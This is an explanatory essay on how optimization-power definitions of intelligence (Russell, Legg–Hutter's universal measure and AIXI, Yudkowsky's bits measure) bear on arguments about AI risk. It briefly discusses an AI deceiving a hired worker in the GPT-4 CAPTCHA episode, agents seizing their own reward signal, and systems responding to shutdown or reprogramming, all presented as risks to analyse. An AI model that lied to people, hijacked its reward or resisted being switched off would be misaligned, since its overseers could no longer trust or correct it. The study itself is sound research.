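# Optimization-Power Definitions of Intelligence and the Sources of AI Risk

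## Why the definition of intelligence matters to arguments about AI risk

Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. The most influential definitions in artificial intelligence measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves its goals, whatever the goals are and however the system works inside. Many arguments that AI could escape human control start from these optimization-power definitions. On rival accounts, intelligence depends on a body, a history of learning, or a fit with particular surroundings. Someone who accepts one of these accounts may find the same arguments confused, because a machine that wrecks the world in pursuit of a trivial goal does not seem intelligent to them.

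### The Russell–Mitchell debate

Two computer scientists had this disagreement in public in February 2021, when Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast whether the pursuit of "true AI" ranks among the gravest existential risks that people now face. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of a widely used AI textbook and spoke for the motion (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021); Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. The organisers' summary, Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, introduced another notion of intelligence by describing the feared machines as having an IQ far above the human level, though IQ is a score for comparing people with one another.

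In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021), Alex Flint, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), thought the two speakers meant different things by "intelligent". By his account, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. She said a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue good or bad goals, and that nobody knows how to write down "good" as a single objective. Flint concluded that Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in service of many goals, while Mitchell meant something close to friendliness or helpfulness. He saw no real disagreement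 between them about powerful autonomous systems or their dangers.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that machines are intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ..." Under this definition, a machine can be intelligent whether or not its objectives are kind, sane or worth having.

Mitchell's position is harder to classify because it relies on a claim about how minds work, not on a definition of intelligence as benevolence. In a newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) had already responded to Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. She argued that emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense form one integrated system in humans, and that a machine with general intelligence would acquire values and social judgment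 along with everything else, though she added, "I can't prove it." Two years later, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture. In an April 2021 podcast interview with Jeremie Harris, published as *Existential risk from AI* (2021), she said "I just don't believe that at all" about the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

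Flint suggests dropping the word "intelligent" and asking what remains of the dispute. Much of it remains, because Russell and Mitchell also disagree about whether engineers can build a machine that steers the future flexibly, across many kinds of task, without human common sense and human values. Russell's argument requires that they can, and Mitchell thinks they probably can't. Flint would have preferred a debate about machines that are intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's. The same disagreement would have come up there, since Mitchell doubts that such machines could get very far.

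Her case for inseparability is suggestive, but it rests on one species. Human reasoning is bound up with emotion and upbringing, but this is much weaker evidence about other routes to intelligence than about the human one. One of her examples is also outdated. She borrowed from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter the idea that a thinking computer might be slow at arithmetic, since it would have no more access to its own circuits than people have to their neurons. Language models now get around this barrier by writing and running programs to do arithmetic, much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

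Even if intelligence requires socialization, socialization does not guarantee safety, because a system can understand people's wishes without acting on them. A commenter on Flint's post pointed out that a capable system could work out what its instructions meant without correcting the objective its training gave it, just as people learn what their parents hoped for and want something else. Harris made a similar point with the example of sociopaths. Mitchell replied that sociopaths are not devoid of emotion and did grow up among other people, but she agreed that they can do great damage. When Harris asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could pose an existential risk, she said it was possible, though very distant.

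She also argued, separately, that general AI was a long way off. The Computing Community Consortium, a US computing research body on whose council she sat, quotes her as saying in the debate that "we are far from reaching that stage." In 2019 she estimated that general AI would take many decades, if not centuries. That forecast looks much weaker now. In *What is intelligence?* (2025), John Vastola, a writing fellow at *Asterisk Magazine*, recalls a well-known picture of human skills as a landscape that machines are slowly flooding. A 2017 version showed art, programming and theorem proving on dry summits. Vastola judged all three at least partly submerged, and AI has advanced further since. But a wrong forecast about timing does not settle the question of separability.

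### Agents, rewards and what a system tends to do

The control arguments use a vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning. An agent, for Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, is "an entity that perceives and acts," which covers people, robots, corporations and thermostats. The environment is everything outside the agent that receives its actions and returns observations. A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions tend to bring about or that someone wants them to bring about. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, designers express the goal as a reward, a number that comes back after each step. A policy is the rule that links what the agent has observed to what it does next, and training searches for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

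r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29.

Russell's example of a social-media feed shows how the policy that earns the most reward can differ from the one the designers wanted. The agent is the program that chooses which items to show, and its environment includes the user. Each click earns a reward, which stands in for what the designers want. They expect the program to learn to show people what they already like. But people with predictable tastes click more reliably, so a policy that gradually makes users more predictable earns more, and Russell argues that training will find it. He also attributes political effects to such feeds, up to the potential end of NATO, but that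 is a much larger claim than the example needs.

He also remarks that these programs "aren't particularly intelligent" but still affect the whole world because they reach billions of people. Capability is what a system can do when directed to do it. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on access, resources and other people as well as on capability. A mediocre program on everyone's phone can have more power than a brilliant one on an isolated computer. Mitchell, arguing from the opposite side, expressed much the same view when she told Harris that machines "not intelligent at all", once people allow them some autonomy, are "much more of a threat" than superintelligence.

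Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A locksmith and a burglar may have the same capability but different propensities. In 2023 newspapers reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and had lied to the worker about why. Mitchell looked into the episode and told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that a person had steered the model throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in. If she is right, the episode is some evidence that the model could produce a useful lie, but hardly any evidence that it would deceive someone unprompted. An evaluation, a test that yields evidence about a system's behaviour, has to be designed with a clear choice between measuring capability and measuring propensity.

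A threat model describes how a property of an AI system could lead to harm. Russell's climate example contains one. A system is very good at finding means to an end, and its operators give it the access to act and an objective that omits something they care about. It then achieves the objective at the expense of what they left out. Each step can fail separately, since the system might lack the ability, have it but not use it that way, or never get the access.

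### What people use a definition for

Vastola reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that a definition of intelligence may be unnecessary, just as the Wright brothers never needed to define flying. Observers could quibble over whether the early machines really flew, but flights went from hundreds of feet to tens of miles, and within about ten years of the first good aircraft, planes had a major role in a world war. Progress in AI is visible in the same way. Vastola finds this reasonable but still thinks a working definition helps separate questions people can investigate from idle ones. A definition also matters more for AI risk than it did for flight, because people argue from the nature of intelligence that machines will escape their makers, an argument that depends on what "intelligence" means and that nobody made about aeroplanes and their pilots.

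In discussions of AI risk, people use a definition of intelligence to rank systems, to supply a premise in arguments about danger, and to decide what to measure in tests.

Ranking is the most familiar of the three, but it is hard to do with a single number. Russell rejects a single numerical scale for machines because a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program has the opposite strengths. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes the point with an imaginary "athletic quotient" whose top scorer would receive every Olympic gold medal. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook section from a French AI safety centre, instead uses two axes: the share of tasks a system can handle and how well it does them compared with skilled people. It contrasts a system with 90% performance on 30% of tasks with another that manages 60% on 70%. Multiplying the figures ranks the second system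 higher, 0.42 to 0.27. But if the first system's narrower range includes breaking into computer networks, the ranking doesn't show which system needs tighter safeguards.

Russell traces one argument for AI risk to Alan Turing. Human intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, and people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, so people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing both times. Human dominance owes something to individual cleverness and a great deal to language, cooperation and inherited knowledge, and a machine could exceed people in cleverness without matching them in the rest. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, which is close to how he defines intelligence,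 so he needs little further argument to get from intelligence to power. The hard question is then whether the machines people are building have that ability and how anyone would know. On Mitchell's account the argument fails, because superhuman intelligence would bring social judgment with it. But a machine without social judgment could still be dangerous, even though it would not count as intelligent on that account.

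The 2023 Munk Debate, held live on a similar motion, included Mitchell again, but Russell did not take part. Interviews with The Hub beforehand revealed another gap in the same argument. Tegmark repeated the old idea that intelligence gives power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denied that an intelligent system will necessarily dominate, observing that even among humans, the smartest are not generally the ones who want to lead. Both could be right, since Tegmark was talking about capability and LeCun about propensity.

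Measurement needs the most precise definition. Legg and Hutter's often-quoted definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," doesn't specify which goals or environments to test, as CeSIA notes. Their universal intelligence measure is an attempt to specify them mathematically. Test-makers can also go wrong by naming a test after the ability they hope it measures. Mitchell cites benchmarks with titles such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding," on which machines had passed the human scores by 2021, and headlines announced that computers read better than people. She argues that programs can succeed on many of those tests by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, without having the skill in the title. She proposes a better science of intelligence as the remedy. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher whom CeSIA quotes, advises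 people who discuss AI risk to talk about capabilities instead of "intelligence." That works well for listing specific hazards, but it is less useful for deciding whether success on some tasks predicts success on others, the question that made a general notion of intelligence attractive.

A definition of intelligence can work well for ranking systems but badly as a premise in an argument about danger. Vastola imagines an impossibly large book that contains the best response to every situation. He calls the book obviously intelligent, and it would rank first by knowledge. But its intelligence is nearly useless for arguing that it is dangerous until somebody reads the book and acts on it.

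### Two families of definition

Under optimization-power definitions, a system's intelligence depends only on its results, not on how it learned its skills or whether it thinks as people do or has experiences. Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", Russell as expected success at one's objectives, and Legg and Hutter as success averaged over many environments. Perceiving, reasoning and learning matter because they help a system act successfully. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends, through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the twentieth century, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

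The other family of definitions concerns where an ability comes from and what it depends on. Embodied accounts tie thought to perception, movement and emotion. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a Santa Fe workshop report, records Mitchell's view that intelligence is hard to understand without seeing the brain as part of a body in a particular environment. Developmental accounts stress learning. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skills, so two equally skilled systems can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a million times more practice. Ecological accounts locate intelligence in how well a strategy fits its setting, so a rule of thumb that works well in one place may fail in another.

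Anyone who uses a definition from either family to argue about AI risk should be able to say whether systems that score high under it also tend to have dangerous abilities, and what, if anything, it implies about how systems will fail. The two families suggest different kinds of failure. Russell expects a capable machine to pursue the wrong objective competently, like an AI system that solves a climate problem by removing the people. Mitchell expects brittleness, and gave Harris the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian.

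## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted an intelligence score that could in principle be given to a person, a dog or a program. They could not use IQ, because machines have no natural population to be compared against. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore turned their definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," into a formula, which is the most exact version of the optimization-power view.

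### From the sentence to the formula

Legg and Hutter's definition mentions an agent, environments and goals. In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… The formula identifies the agent with its policy, π, which gives the probability of each next action and could belong to a chess program or a person pressing keys. The environment, μ, is a rule for the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far.

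Since a tester can't assume that every agent understands instructions, Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards, as animal trainers do. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, another guess may pay better, and an agent that keeps count of the results will discover this.

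Next comes a measure of success in a single environment. Discounting future rewards by a factor γ, as in the previous section, would commit the measure to one planning horizon. With γ = 0.95 an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in such an environment is its expected total reward:

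V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The "wide range" becomes every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes games of chance, since the odds of a coin toss are computable even though the result is not, and no known law of physics falls outside the class. But the class is infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average, so simple environments should have more weight.

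To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer, the reference machine, print it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, because a bit has two possible values. The universal intelligence measure, written Υ (upsilon), adds up the weighted results:

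Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class

A complex environment can be easy, since it could be full of intricate patterns and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, and difficulty affects the score only through the rewards that agents earn.

Legg and Hutter argued that the formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it only plays chess, and chess takes many bits to describe. A program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, and one that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still. Planning also helps, which they illustrate with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives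 a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives nothing at first and then sixteen times the resting reward on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead climbs only by accident. Legg and Hutter could not tell where humans would rank. They thought a brain specialized for human senses might score little better than some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

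Υ is a weighted sum, so averaging the environments before the agent acts gives the same result as averaging its scores afterwards. The averaged environment is a mixture, ξ, in which each environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). An agent's universal intelligence is its value in this mixture, V(π, ξ). The best possible agent treats the weights as its initial degrees of belief about which environment it is in and maximizes expected reward accordingly. Hutter defined this agent in 2000 and named it AIXI, and he and Legg later derived their measure from its equations.

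In every cycle AIXI first updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so that environments which predicted the history badly lose weight. It then works out the expected reward of every possible course of action up to the end of its lifetime, m, and takes the first step of the best one:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The sums run over the percepts e that the environment might send, each consisting of an observation and a reward. The maxima run over AIXI's later actions. The double bar means that the mixture gives the probabilities of percepts given the actions. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action already has a high expected value whenever the information it yields would raise later rewards enough.

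AIXI is optimal only on average. A more specialized agent can beat it in a particular environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge about Earth, while an ordinary self-driving system starts with a good deal.

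### A toy case, and the choice of reference machine

Suppose that only three environments exist. Their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on reference machine A, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on machine B. A generalist agent earns half the available reward in every environment. A specialist earns almost none in the first two and all of it in the third.

| | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
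|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environment 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environment 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On machine A, the generalist scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375 and the specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2. With the same two agents on machine B, the generalist still scores 0.4375, but the specialist scores 0.0125 + 0.025 + 0.5 = 0.5375 and wins.

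A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity guarantees that changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a constant, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Even a small constant can affect how agents rank, because the weights are powers of two. In the toy case the constant is two bits, which multiplies or divides a weight by four, enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents so long as the machine was simple.

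*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Some legitimate reference machine gives this environment a very high weight. An AIXI built on that machine follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than some tiny reward ε, because any departure seems very likely to end all reward. It never learns that departing would not have this result, because it could only find out by departing.

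An AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the tester picks the right machine. Leike and Hutter, who call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective," also describe a mixture that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so the score in effect tests one arbitrary choice.

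When a program just predicts a sequence, a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of errors, because the program sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial beliefs weigh strongly enough against an action, it never takes that action and never gets the evidence that would correct them.

A defender of the measure can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. The physicist Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how briefly they can imitate each other, and found that none exists. Another option is to admit only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine. Someone must still choose the standard machine, and the test may not exclude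 the rigged ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a rigged machine with ε at one in a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the standard one. Translation in the other direction needs a longer program for more complicated policies, but "do nothing" is a very short policy.

Suppose environment 3 in the toy case is the dangerous one, such as breaking into a hospital's computer network. On machine A, the specialist has less than half the generalist's total score even though it is twice as good at the break-in. Any total between 0.125 and 0.75 is also compatible with both complete inability to break in and complete mastery of it. An agent that is perfect in the first two environments but fails completely in the third scores 0.75, and one that is perfect in the third but fails completely in the others scores 0.125.

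With realistic tasks the gap is far wider. A program that describes a hospital network might be many thousands of bits long, so that environment would directly contribute almost nothing to Υ. A high score could still be a warning, because an agent that learns quickly in very many environments can probably learn to attack networks as well. But this is an empirical claim about how abilities correlate, and it doesn't follow from the weights. A low score also doesn't show that a specialist agent is safe.

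A tester could choose machine B so that the dangerous environment counts most. The score would then track the danger, but only because someone had already decided what was dangerous. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, consider a reference machine that resembles the real world closely enough that each challenge's weight matches its real-world likelihood. That would make the score more relevant to ordinary usefulness, but the weighting would still be wrong for risk because the worst hazards may be rare.

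### What else the formula leaves out

The score is not computable, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Even with that problem solved, AIXI's planning would take far too much computation to be practical. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness, under which an infinite sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check every regularity, yet the definition is better than a list of checks that somebody could design a sequence to pass. This is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but it also means that any score reported for an actual system comes from some finite test, with whatever flaws that test has.

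Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the measure. They describe limits on resources as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence, and argue that a rat with human problem-solving ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept that a gigantic table of prepared answers, like the impossibly large book Vastola imagines, counts as intelligent if it performs well. Similarly, Leike and Hutter prove that a program can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by storing AIXI's first k moves in a table, for large enough k, whatever it does afterwards. An agent's score does depend on how much experience it needs, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns.

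The score leaves out how much computation an agent needs, which matters a great deal for a threat model. A system that needs more computation than the world has cannot run, so it cannot harm anyone. If two systems have equal scores but one needs a thousandth of the computation, a thousand copies of it can run on the computation the other needs.

The tester also defines the agent's goal, in the form of a reward. Leike and Hutter point out that a perfect reward minimizer gets the lowest possible score. Yet it is exactly as hard to build as AIXI and steers events just as skilfully, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one into the other. A low Υ can therefore mean either that an agent is incompetent or that it is very competent at something the tester did not ask for. Measures of optimization power in bits avoid this ambiguity by starting from the preferences attributed to the agent.

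Legg and Hutter concede that the physical universe contains no reward signals, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards. They treat this system as part of the environment for convenience. If the agent controlled the goal system, they write, "the perfect agent could simply give itself constant maximum reward," which they compare to a person taking drugs. The formula excludes this case by assumption, because the agent can affect its rewards only by acting on an environment whose rules are fixed.

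The last omission is the agent's own place in the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think the game is simulating him. In the formula, π stays the same whatever μ does. The environment can stop sending percepts, which Leike and Hutter suggest one might read as the agent's death, but it can't rewrite the agent's program or erase its memory. Also, every environment in the class is computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI. An actual AI system runs on hardware that people can switch off or reprogram, and some of the most important questions about its behaviour concern how it responds to the possibility of either.

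### Computable tests

Legg and Veness built a practical test and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided the calculation of K altogether. If a computer writes a program by choosing its bits at random, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that particular program, so short programs turn up more often in just the way the formula requires. The test generates N random programs, treats each one as an environment, runs the agent in it and takes the plain average of the rewards:

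AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ (total reward in environment i)

The reference machine ran BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, since no general method can identify the programs that will never finish. A switch at the start of each program set whether its rewards were reversed, so that random agents would score zero on average.

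Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. At the longest setting, 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random action scored lowest, followed by a program that tracks only the average reward for each action, and then by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. It did less well against the others in shorter runs, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. Its score rose steadily when it was allowed to search further before each move, but longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a context of eight.

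The agents' order hardly changed when Legg and Veness used more symbols, swapped the positions of observation and reward, or allowed more computing time. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of reference machine, but these were small variations on one machine, and they called the result a single data point. Almost 40% of the environments were programs of ten symbols or fewer, and success at puzzles that small is some way from the abilities that worry people. The test also approximates the measure that AIXI maximizes, so an agent designed to approximate AIXI ought to score highest.

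José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a test that would also work for people, animals and very slow or very fast machines. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they start from the same loop of actions and rewards but sum only over environments that can distinguish between agents, respond at once and have balanced rewards. They replace K with a computable measure of complexity and give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Some versions of their test also take the agent's speed into account. The "anytime" versions adapt the difficulty to the examinee during the test, so a tester can stop at any moment with an approximate score, which becomes more accurate with more time.

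Their research project, anYnt, ran from 2009 to 2011 and tested people on a simplified version. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) gave the same test to humans and to Q-learning to see whether the scores matched the real difference in intelligence between them. The scores did not match it, and Legg and Veness report that the humans did no better than the simplest table-based form of Q-learning. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

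One could conclude that humans are less intelligent than they suppose, at least across computable environments in general. A more natural conclusion is that the sample left out most of what human intelligence is good for, but anyone who draws it is judging the test by a prior opinion about who is intelligent. The project's website, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists a later proposal, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, intended to weight environments more realistically.

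The C-test, an earlier related test from 1998, consists of predicting the next item in sequences of known complexity. It involves no actions and therefore no exploration. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses language models as its point of reference.

### Putting the agent inside the world

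In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a replacement for the formula, called space-time embedded intelligence. They wanted to drop assumptions about AIXI, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists as perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an inability to modify itself. In their version, π is no longer a fixed rule outside μ. The designers choose only the agent's first program, whose length the formula limits. Because the environment then computes what that program does and what it becomes, it can damage, alter or copy the agent. The goal is to maximize the expected utility of the whole future that follows from the first program.

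In the most extreme form, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Without a fixed boundary around the agent, it is hard to prove anything about what a good agent would do.

They examine a smaller change themselves. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts, whereas their "joint AIXI" assigns probabilities to the entire history of actions and percepts, as if one set of laws produced both. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted both the agent's actions and its percepts.

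This natural-looking step can stop the agent from learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest environment, which returns each action as the reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The sequence comes from an imagined adversary, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores learning in environments without randomness.

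Reflective oracles change the class of environments instead. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device, and answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If the sum runs over all environments that a computer with such an oracle could simulate, a version of AIXI that uses the oracle is itself in the class. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underrated, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle, improving its answers indefinitely. In their view, its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves its own program.

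Another variant, Self-AIXI, replaces part of the maximization with self-prediction. AIXI assumes that it will choose perfectly at every later step, but Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy. It uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its later actions, and picks the best next action given that prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to environments that are as hard to compute as the agent, by letting the policies and the environments share one reflective oracle.

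Self-AIXI still treats agent and environment as independent, with a joint weight of 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(μ)). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, containing both the agent and its environment, and it gets more weight the shorter the program that describes the whole. Two similar agents can be described together more briefly than two different ones, so the weights favour universes in which other agents resemble the predicting agent. An agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will choose.

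The difference shows when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent defects if it regards its choice as independent of the other player's, but cooperates if it regards its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. This predictor is an idealization that no one could run as a program.

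A tester using Υ compares agents by swapping them in and out of the same environments. This doesn't work with a universe in this sense, because it already includes its agent's policy. Orseau and Ring make comparison possible by varying the first program and letting the rest follow, but the resulting score is for a starting point rather than an agent that persists.

Genewein and colleagues mention the embedded work as an answer to two of the theory's known shortcomings, and they concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that act in this one. They use Υ to argue that intelligence forms a continuum with a definite upper end, but call this use "not literal." They base their thresholds on human performance. An "AGI" is a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands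 of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

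## Measuring how far an agent steers outcomes

The tester who calculates Υ chooses the rewards, so an agent that skilfully pursues something else looks incompetent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, wanted a measure based on the agent's own preferences. In a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed asking how rarely a result that the agent likes at least as much as the actual one would occur if nothing were aiming for it.

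### Counting the better outcomes

The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without saying how much better one is than another, and a way to measure the space of possible outcomes. For a finite list, counting will do. The measurer counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, divides by the total, and takes a logarithm because the fractions soon become tiny:

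optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least as good, counting the one achieved, and 4/1,024 is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, so the agent scores 8 bits. It would score 10 bits for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

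The result depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes, even if the agent does exactly the same thing. Splitting each of the top four outcomes into 16 variants that the agent ranks equally makes 64 of 1,084 outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, which gives about 4.1 bits. Splitting the other 1,020 outcomes each into 16 instead makes it 4 of 16,324, or about 12 bits.

Probabilities can replace the counts. If each original outcome had a 1/1,024 chance of happening without the agent, its 16 variants share that chance and the score stays at 8 bits. Yudkowsky interprets the score this way, as how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed no optimizer was involved. But someone has to choose the probabilities. For a chess program, they might come from random legal moves. It is much less clear what the world would look like without a particular government, or without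 the thousands of AI agents working inside a company. As with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, the score depends heavily on a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine.

Measuring optimization also requires knowing what the agent wants. Suppose a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have scored 30 bits, and anyone can invent such a mind afterwards. To rule this out, Yudkowsky requires that attributing a goal shorten the total description of what happens. Stating the sequence as the goal adds about 30 bits to the description and removes about 30, so the total is no shorter. Attributing a goal is useful when people can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there, as when they expect a chess master to win but can't predict the moves.

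A commenter objected that the score resembles a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. A 10-bit result has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without an optimizer. But if any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, the 10-bit result is evidence that there was no optimizer. A large score is therefore good evidence of an optimizer only if an optimizer would have made such a result fairly likely.

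### Rarity, stakes and difficulty

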